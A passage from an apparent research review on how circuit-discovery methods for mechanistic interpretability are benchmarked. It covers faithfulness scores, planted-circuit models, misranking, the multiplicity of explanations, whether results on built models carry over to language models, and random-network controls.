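The benchmark summarises these values in two ways. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 2 at every size would have a CPR of 2 and a CMD of 1, while a faithfulness of 1 at every size would give a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

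The highest CPR for indirect objects in Google's Gemma-2 2B is 3.20, which means that the circuits, averaged over their sizes, favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the model did. Such circuits could help someone who wants to strengthen the behaviour, but they describe the model poorly, so CMD is the more relevant score for explanations.

Both scores give every percentage point of circuit size equal weight. Circuits with more than half of the edges therefore determine half of the score, while circuits no larger than the indirect-object circuit determine about 3 per cent of it. For example, random circuits have a CPR of about 0.25, which is what we would expect if they recovered nothing until they had half of the edges. The benchmark joins its measurements with straight lines, so a rise from 0 at half size to 1 at full size adds a triangle of area ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. A method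 could do well on CMD even if its small circuits, the ones a person might hope to understand, were poor.

### Planted and pretrained models side by side

Mueller and colleagues also used InterpBench's procedure to train a small model containing a simplified indirect-object circuit. They knew the circuit's edges, so they could calculate an AUROC. The table shows the three combinations of pretrained model and task on which they ran every method.

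| Method | AUROC, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2, indirect objects | CMD, Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | CMD, Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
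| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Information flow, no interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Single neurons, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Single neurons, plain gradients | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Exact swap of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The rankings agree only in part. The rank correlation calculated from these figures is about 0 between the planted model and GPT-2, which means no relation. Between the planted model and Qwen, it is 0.65 for indirect objects and 0.55 for multiple choice. The correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen on indirect objects is only 0.47, so the ranking on the planted model matched the ranking on Qwen at least as well as the ranking on GPT-2 did. With only ten methods and one planted model, all these correlations are rough.

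Exact swapping accounts for much of the disagreement. It came first on GPT-2 but last on the planted model, even though it replaces the value on each edge in turn and measures the effect, which plain EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that the effects of changing single edges may not predict the effect of changing many together. Its AUROC of 0.28 is well below chance, so the reversed ranking would score 0.72. A score this low could result from many true edges receiving negative scores, though Mueller and colleagues do not say whether this happened.

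The comparison is more informative about the choice of ablation. EAP had a better CMD when it ablated with counterfactual values than with averages on all 11 combinations of pretrained model and task. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because the benchmark also ablates with counterfactual values. The planted model's answer key does not depend on the ablation used for scoring, and on that model averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73). The advantage of counterfactual values on pretrained models may therefore come partly from using the same ablation in the method and the test.

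That difference is small, and the planted model may not be a reliable test. Random scores had an AUROC of 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5, so gaps of 0.05 may mean little. EAP's median on Tan and colleagues' 16 planted models was 0.960, which suggests that this model is unusually difficult or its answer key is imperfect. Geng and colleagues left InterpBench's own indirect-object model out of their experiments because they could not confirm an edge-by-edge version of its answer key. Mueller and colleagues trained a separate model, but on the same simplified circuit.

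### Newer methods on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods, another filtered out edges whose effect changed sign when the team resampled the data, and the third scored whole paths from input to output. The averaging team had the best CPR scores, and the filtering team did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner".

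Some of the gains look larger than they are when the scores compared come from different test sets. On the competition's private test set, the best averaging method had a CPR of 2.43 for indirect objects in GPT-2, compared with 2.39 for exact swapping. The score of 2.30 that Mueller and colleagues give for exact swapping is from the public test set. Some methods were also inconsistent across models. Path scoring had a CMD of 0.02 for indirect objects in GPT-2 and 0.57 for the same task in Qwen.

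None of the submissions has a score on the planted model, so we cannot tell whether the new methods find circuits closer to the models' mechanisms or only circuits that do well on the faithfulness test. Scoring them on several planted models would take little extra work.

### When the more faithful circuit is worse

The benchmark assumes that a more faithful circuit is a better one. Geng and colleagues (October 2026) tested this assumption on four tasks with circuits proposed by researchers and ten InterpBench tasks. They measured each circuit twice, on separate sets of 100 prompts. The first measure, F, is faithfulness: how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, using the KL divergence. The second, Q, is usually the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give the same answer. If B and W are equally large circuits, *misranking* means that

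Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

so that someone who selects by faithfulness ends up with the circuit that reproduces the model's answers less well.

To keep any discovery method from influencing the results, they first made the candidate circuits themselves. They took each known or proposed circuit and replaced between one edge and 75 per cent of its edges with random others, keeping its size constant. For one task they replaced whole heads. They then measured F with resampled values, averages and zeros, but always measured Q with resampled values. When they used resampled values for both, they found that 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of candidate pairs were misranked on the tasks with proposed circuits, and 0.7 to 16.3 per cent on the InterpBench tasks.

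The next table pools the tasks using their counts and shows how often the wrong choice would lower agreement by at least 5 percentage points.

| Values used for F | Proposed circuits: misranked | Cost of 5 points or more | InterpBench: misranked | Cost of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 5.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Averages | 15.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| Zeros | 32.1% | 21.0% | 33.2% | 23.2% |

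Serious errors are rare under resampling. On the tasks with proposed circuits, the median loss was 1 percentage point. Each prompt had three sets of resampled values, so for a task with one answer per prompt, this is three answers out of 300, and some of these losses may be due to chance. Choosing circuits by zero ablation is much worse and would often lead to large losses. But Q itself uses resampled values, so the last row partly measures how much the results differ between zeros and resampled values.

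F and Q can also differ when neither is wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. Circuit W gives 0.48 and 0.52, while circuit B gives 0.95 and 0.05. Only B favours "Mary", as the model does, but W's probabilities are far closer to the model's, with a KL divergence of 0.01 compared with 0.69 for B. B is not obviously the better account of the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that small changes can flip an answer when two options are almost equally likely. They also found misranking with two other measures of faithfulness, at 6.1 and 5.2 per cent of pairs under resampling, compared with 3.7 per cent for KL across all 14 tasks.

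Misranking was more common among circuits produced by discovery methods. On the tasks with proposed circuits, again under resampling, it affected 13.2 per cent of pairs from subnetwork probing on edges, 15.9 per cent from EAP, 20.6 per cent from ACDC and 24.4 per cent from EAP with integrated gradients. The average loss was between 0.9 and 2 points. One likely reason is that a single method tends to return circuits of similar quality, which are harder to rank than random edits. A small difference in faithfulness is therefore a weak reason to choose one of these circuits over another.

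### What the planted circuits added

Geng and colleagues could have found misranking on language models alone, but the planted circuits helped them interpret it. The ten planted circuits had Q values between 97.3 and 100 per cent, so circuits that we have independent reason to believe in score highly on this measure. The Python circuit's score of 34 per cent is therefore more likely to reflect a problem with that circuit than with the measure.

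The planted circuits also show that faithfulness can usually be used to identify the right circuit when it is measured with resampled values. Edited circuits with a lower Q then beat the planted one on faithfulness in at most 9.3 per cent of comparisons on any InterpBench task, and the average loss was always below 0.35 points. With zeros, this happened in 71.7 per cent of comparisons on one task, with an average loss of 61 points. InterpBench's training may be partly responsible, since it allows components outside the circuit to supply constants that zero ablation removes. But it cannot fully explain the result, because zeros did almost as badly on GPT-2's circuit for comparing years, where the rate was 55.6 per cent and the average loss was 26 points.

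The planted circuits also show a weakness in Q. On nine of the ten tasks, circuits found by EAP with integrated gradients agreed with the full model more often, on average, than the planted circuit did. On the tenth, both scored 100 per cent. A higher Q therefore does not mean that a circuit is closer to the mechanism the makers put there.

The size of the circuits helps to explain this. InterpBench's key lists components, and Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of each component to reproduce their behaviour. In one model, this turned 30 listed edges into 587. A discovered circuit with 587 edges could contain all 30 plus others that improve agreement, or it could omit some of the 30 and compensate in other ways. Q would not distinguish the two cases. Geng and colleagues accept that Q measures behaviour and cannot establish that a circuit is the mechanism. On the planted models,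 they could define the better circuit as the one with more of the listed edges and check how often it is also the more faithful one.

### Restoring the intact signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to context distortion, the unfamiliar inputs that ablation gives a circuit's components. To test this, they selected 100 pairs with a cost of at least 0.5 points, all misranked on both sets of prompts and half of them from InterpBench. They then restored random groups of connections outside the circuits to their values in the intact model. They made up to 50 attempts per pair and counted a ranking as corrected only if the same groups corrected it on both sets of prompts.

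They succeeded with 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that were misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough. A circuit's score can evidently depend on a few signals from outside it.

This is good evidence that the context affects the ranking, but weaker evidence that faithfulness ranks circuits more accurately when the context is intact, because 50 random attempts might also overturn many correct rankings. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show whether restoration favours the better circuit or the rankings are simply fragile. Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new score, because restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself.

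### Different inputs, different circuits

The circuit a method finds also depends on the inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and must continue with D. The study drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control. It ran ACDC three times on each of these five conditions in five language models, producing 75 circuits.

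In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37 per cent of their combined edges. Two circuits from the same band, found on fresh samples, shared only 38 per cent. Nearly all of the difference between circuits therefore came from the instability of the search, and the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

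To test whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

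A pipeline that cannot detect different mechanisms would give the same result, so the researchers also needed a case where the mechanisms do differ. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six of these models, they confirmed by direct ablation that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. The same pipeline found circuits with little overlap, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The built models are valuable here because they show that a negative result on a language model is not simply due to an insensitive test.

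The evidence for a single mechanism is still incomplete. The researchers swapped internal states between inputs from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped state at least 94 per cent of the time. But the swaps worked best in late layers, at the position where the model gives its answer. By then the state may already contain the answer, in which case swapping it would change the output however the model had computed it. The models also reached their answers in later layers for rare words than for common ones, and the researchers have not explained why.

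The result also depends on the rule for which edges to keep. One rule keeps only the selected edges, and another keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. In the largest model, the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions was 85 percentage points higher under the second rule. A proposed circuit specified only by its heads, as the indirect-object circuit often is, can therefore look nearly complete even if nobody has identified which connections matter.

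These experiments also cast doubt on the benchmark's ranking for small circuits. EAP with integrated gradients did best on average in Mueller and colleagues' comparison, but on the copying task its circuits reached only 2 to 15 per cent accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC circuits of the same size reached 88 to 96 per cent. The results do not contradict each other, because the benchmark did not include ACDC or this task. However, ACDC's circuits contained only about 3 to 12 per cent of the edges, and results for circuits of that size have little influence on CPR and CMD.

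### What real models can show without an answer key

A hypothesis about a real model can fail a test because the hypothesis is wrong or because the method is inadequate. Another part of the benchmark tests whether language models add by carrying the one. There is a carry in 17 + 25, because the units add up to 12, but not in 30 + 47. If a method has correctly located the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, no method produced the expected answer in Llama more than 65 per cent of the time, even at the best layer. The methods may have failed to find the carry, or Llama may not add that way.

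A high score can also be ambiguous. In the competition, new methods for locating variables raised the success rate from 75 to about 84 per cent when the variable was a city's continent. These methods learn a non-linear transformation of the model's activations. Arad and colleagues warn that such a transformation may be flexible enough to find variables that the model does not contain.

If an explanation predicts the wrong result for a swap, these tests still show that it is wrong or incomplete as stated, whatever the true mechanism is. They can also show that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour under a particular ablation, or that two circuits can replace each other on the inputs tested. To learn more about the carry, researchers could build one into several small models and include others that add without it. If a method found a carry only in the small models that had one, and found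 none in Llama, we would have some reason to doubt that Llama carries the one.

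## What a score on a built model says about a real one

How much reason depends on whether results from small built models carry over to Llama. Researchers rely on the same step whenever they use planted circuits to judge a method. Suppose a method has found the circuits in InterpBench and now returns a circuit of 68 edges for some behaviour of GPT-2 Small. To conclude that this circuit is probably right, we need four premises:

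1. Similar internals: GPT-2 Small resembles the built models in whatever makes the method succeed or fail.
2. Similar kinds of answer: a short list of components and connections can describe what GPT-2 Small does, as it can for the built models.
3. A single right answer: only one such list fits the evidence, so a method that finds a good one has found the right one.
4. Similar difficulty of search: the method copes with 32,000 edges about as well as it did with far fewer.

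| Objection | Premise in doubt |
|---|---|
| Built models lack the overlapping features and backup components of language models | 1 |
| Planting leaves side effects, such as traces of fine-tuning | 1 |
| A large network may have no short description | 2 |
| Several explanations may fit equally well | 3 |
| Some methods search with the same swaps that certify the planted circuit | 3 and 4 |
| A language model has vastly more candidate circuits | 4 |

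Some results bear on the whole inference from built models to real ones. Discovery methods ranked somewhat similarly on Mueller and colleagues' planted model and on Qwen-2.5, but their ranking on the planted model had no relation to their ranking on GPT-2. In Khan and colleagues' test, the language model that best described planted components explained only one of ten components in Llama. Both comparisons are small, and neither shows which premise failed.

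Finding a circuit means choosing a subset of a model's edges. A model with 30 edges has about a billion subsets, while for a model with 32,000 edges the number of subsets has more than 9,600 digits. Every method therefore takes shortcuts, such as ranking edges one at a time. A shortcut that works when a few components do all the computation may fail when thousands each contribute a little.

The second premise can fail even when a method makes no mistakes. The modular-addition networks keep their structure in directions and frequencies, which no list of edges can express. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also points out that every circuit is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself. Changing the level of detail produces other interpretations, so it makes sense to ask for a single right answer only after choosing a level.

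### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of a small network at a fixed level of detail, allowing only explanations in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR. They trained the network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, so it was small enough to search exhaustively, and they searched in two directions.

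The first search started from circuits. It ran every possible subnetwork by itself, with everything else deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, it then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that the gates agreed with the neurons' activations. It found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

The second search started from algorithms. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "at least one input is on, and not both". Méloux and colleagues took two of these and looked for groups of neurons that might carry the intermediate values. They tested each candidate with interchange interventions, requiring the network to respond to every swap exactly as the algorithm would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

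They repeated the experiment with other networks and logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. The first search's counts are underestimates, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent did in the second.

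Language models are much larger, which suggests even more explanations. Even a network only somewhat larger, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. But language models also do many things at once, and when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, then levelled off. These trends point in opposite directions, so we cannot extrapolate from them to a language model.

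### How different the explanations are

The totals exaggerate how much the interpretations disagree. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In several of them, one first-layer neuron is on unless both inputs are on, and another is on only if both inputs are off. A neuron in the next layer receives both signals. One interpretation labels it "OR" and another labels it a copy of the first signal. These labels differ only when the first signal is off and the second is on, which can't happen because both inputs would have to be on and off at once.

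The 24 interpretations reduce to six if we merge those that assign the same 0s and 1s on every real input. Much of the remaining variety seems to come from the restriction to two values. The published cut-off points imply that each first-layer neuron has at least three levels of activity, for zero, one or two active inputs. The search had to divide those levels into "on" and "off", and more than one division worked. Describing the neuron as counting its active inputs would cover all of these divisions.

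The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss because they use different neurons and connections. Some may be other circuits with harmless extra parts, since the search kept every subnetwork that worked. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation in their experiments.

### What would restore uniqueness

More demanding interventions can eliminate some candidates. In the XOR circuit, a researcher could swap one first-layer neuron and leave the other unchanged, creating the combination that never occurs naturally. "OR" and "copy" would then predict different results.

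*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output when B is set to zero, and a circuit with only B does so when A is set to zero. The two circuits are the same size and the network is symmetrical, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either one. The table shows what happens when the input is 0 and a researcher forces one component to 1.

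| Run on input 0 | Network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. Adding a test can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. But we know which interventions will separate the candidates in this network, whereas finding them in a large network is an unsolved problem. The second XOR search used interchange interventions and still found 159 matches.

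Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard from *causal abstraction*, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. They also accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable, or unnecessary for people who only want to predict and control a model. That is reasonable, but anyone who takes this view should not score a method by its agreement with a single answer key.

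### Several circuits in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports rival circuits in GPT-2 for the indirect-object task. The researchers found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, about 4 per cent of their combined total. With everything else set to zero, each circuit gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one every time. The researchers object that both Tracr and InterpBench reward agreement with one predefined circuit, which assumes premise 3.

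They conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, but their figures leave this uncertain. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including 93 per cent of the second circuit, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between two names. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, we might expect it to keep working. Perhaps it needs the 96 shared edges, or perhaps it works only when the rest of the model is inactive. The search also trained each circuit so that removing it would harm the model, which makes the result harder to interpret.

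A similar doubt applies to single neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as a riddle whose answer is Scar, the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model favour Simba. The procedure worked for 28 of 32 question-model pairs across three small language models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer.

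These subsets may all carry a single signal spread over many neurons, rather than being rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and separate subsets were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13). If 12 neurons each shift the answer slightly in the same direction, and any four are enough to change it, then many different groups of four can change it.

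Researchers also disagree about whether differences between circuits matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that, for both copying and subject-verb agreement, different circuits could largely replace one another. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Premise 3 is therefore in real doubt for language models, although the evidence for separate mechanisms is weaker than the low overlap between circuits suggests.

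### Does planting make the answer unique?

What we can infer about a real model from a score on a built one depends on what we ask the method to find. If we ask which components change the output when swapped one at a time, every network has exactly one correct set, because we can test each component. Strict training makes this set match the planted circuit almost exactly, apart from a few planted components that do nothing important.

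If the goal is to find a set of edges that reproduces the model's answers, planting a circuit guarantees that one good solution exists, but there may be others. Geng and colleagues found circuits in InterpBench models that agreed with the full model more often than the planted ones did. The benchmark counts only the planted circuit as correct, so a method that returned a different one would score lower even if it met that goal.

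ACDC's high scores suggest that it does not return circuits very different from the planted ones, but a method designed to look for alternatives might. Someone could test this by running the search from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* on InterpBench, with a penalty for using the planted edges. If the search found a second working circuit, they could check whether swaps in it have the effects that the program predicts. The circuit would be a true alternative to the planted one if it passed this check, and failure would show that the faithfulness test is too lenient.

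### Is the test circular?

Strict training verifies a circuit by swapping values between inputs, and ACDC searches for one in the same way. One could object that the benchmark confirms its answer with the same method it is supposed to test.

A very simple method could swap each component in turn and keep those that change the output. On the main InterpBench models, it would reject nearly everything outside the planted circuit, because training continued until swapping those components stopped mattering. It would find much less in GPT-2 Small, where single swaps rarely change the answer. Its high score on InterpBench would mainly reflect how the networks were made. This is a problem for premise 4, because training made the search unusually easy for methods that use swaps.

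The circuit used as the answer key comes from a program, and Gupta and colleagues assigned its attention heads at random before training. ACDC's output therefore does not determine the answer key, so the test is not circular in that stricter sense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that methods free to search for a match between an algorithm and a network can find one even in random networks. Strict training avoids this problem because it fixes each variable's place in advance.

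Using swaps does not guarantee a good score either. On the planted model that Mueller and colleagues trained, the method that swaps every edge exactly had the lowest AUROC. The model was trained by swapping larger units, so success with those units did not make individual edges easy to rank.

The objection therefore matters most when comparing methods that use swaps with methods that read the weights or set components to zero. Two swap-based methods share the advantage, so we can still learn which searches better. Researchers could test how much the advantage matters by scoring the same methods on compiled models, where the key comes from the written weights. If swap-based methods lead only on strictly trained models, the training probably explains their lead.

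### The worst-case defence

Gupta and colleagues concede that their models are small and each do only one thing, so success on them may not carry over. They defend the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that if a method can't find accurate circuits in these models, it will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This argument depends only on the claim that every obstacle in the small models is also present in the large ones, not on all four premises.

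Much of the evidence supports that claim. A language model has more edges, tasks and backup components than an InterpBench model, and circuits were already harder to find in InterpBench models than in compiled ones. If a method fails because it cannot rank a few hundred edges correctly, we have no reason to expect it to do better with 32,000.

The defence fails when the obstacle comes from how the small models were made. For instance, the InterpBench models' very small gradients may have hurt EAP, and that problem need not arise elsewhere. A language model's next-word predictions are often uncertain, so its loss responds more to small changes. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP performed respectably on several pretrained models when it used counterfactual values. If we had rejected EAP because of its low score on InterpBench, we might have done so for the wrong reason.

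EAP's failure is uncertain, since it came close to ACDC when Tan and colleagues reran the comparison. Researchers could settle the matter by running EAP on InterpBench with the difference between two answers' raw scores in place of the usual loss. Unlike the loss, this difference does not flatten out as a model grows more confident. If EAP then found the circuits, the flat loss would explain its earlier poor results. If it still failed, that would be stronger evidence against EAP.

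A low score on a built model is evidence against a method on real models only when we know why the method failed and have reason to think that the same cause is present in the real models. The defence is sound with that condition, which it needs because a simpler system can be difficult in ways that a more complex one is not. Jonas and Kording's argument from the processor to the brain has the same weakness.

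### Calibration on known cases

Even with a perfect answer key, a benchmark needs a precise definition of what the method should find. A simple test for an input-attribution method is a model that adds up its inputs. With inputs of 3, 5 and −2, the output is 6, and the contributions are 3, 5 and −2. Deleting one input at a time and measuring how much the output drops gives these numbers. The gradient gives 1, 1 and 1, because increasing any input raises the output by the same amount. This is correct for sensitivity but wrong for contribution, so we can't score the gradient until we decide which of the two we mean by "importance".

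Addition and Fourier waves have exact mathematical definitions, but nobody has defined "represents cars" or "searches for a plan" exactly enough to build it into a model. Researchers can build in a particular program that searches, but a method that finds that program might fail to detect search in a network that searches differently. This limits premise 2, and building more models of the same kind will not remove the limit.

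If we train a network realistically, we do not know whether it learned the algorithm we expected, but forcing it to learn that algorithm may make it unrealistic. Someone could therefore raise their score on InterpBench by exploiting side effects of strict training and learn nothing about language models, so a higher score is not an achievement in itself, as a correct answer on a mathematics test is.

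Calibration on known cases is necessary for trusting a method, even though it is not sufficient. If nobody has tested a method on a known case, it may have an unnoticed high error rate, and comparing its results with what seems plausible will not reveal it. Sanity checks can eliminate poor methods, but when two methods pass and then disagree about a model, choosing between them requires a case where the answer is known.

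Researchers could learn more from a benchmark by building a graded series of models instead of a single collection. They could plant the same circuit with no backup component, then with one, two and four, and measure how each method's accuracy changes. They could also vary the number of tasks that share a layer. A method whose accuracy falls steeply with the second backup is unlikely to work on a language model. If its accuracy hardly changes, premise 1 becomes easier to accept, because one known difference between built and real models didn't matter.

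### Controls that need no answer key

Other checks work directly on the real model, so they don't require generalizing from small models to large ones. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested a great many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

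The usual such system is a network with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that maps of the important parts of an image can stay plausible after someone randomises the model, and Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders extract apparently meaningful features from untrained transformers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply the method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and calculate

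p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 8/101, or 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get below that threshold if none of them matches.

The paper tries this on probes, the small classifiers that look for a feature in a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was favourable far better than guessing would, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random copies of the model. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than their random counterparts. A third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The initial word vectors accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Random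 layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers were clearly ahead of the random ones by the end of the model.

If a probe's score is compared only with guessing, information that was already in the words counts as something the network learned. Comparing the score with those from random copies of the network corrects for this. A random network still passes on much of the information it receives, so a probe can correctly find parts of speech there, but it would be wrong to attribute them to training.

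The right control depends on the claim. Researchers can test what the trained layers add by randomising those layers and keeping the word vectors. They can test whether a probe has merely fitted noise by shuffling the labels. A control for circuits is harder to find, because a language model with random weights cannot do the task. However, Méloux and colleagues found untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, and these also had several explanations. Those explanations may be true, since the networks do compute the gate.

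A control can also be too easy to pass. In a separate experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect held on new questions. Yet replacing the neurons' values with those from a question about another country had no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. The neurons passed the comparison with random ones because they supplied nearly constant values that the model needs, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

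*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes also checking whether a circuit stays the same across inputs for one task and whether it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole components passed the first check but failed the second, because they consisted largely of the same MLP layers whatever the task. Circuits made of single neurons did the reverse. InterpBench could not have revealed the overlap between tasks, because each of its models has only one task and so no second circuit to compare.

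Each of these controls can show that a claim lacks support, but a false explanation may pass them all. Researchers could use planted models to measure how often that happens. They could take circuits with a known number of wrong edges, apply each control, and record how many of the wrong circuits pass.
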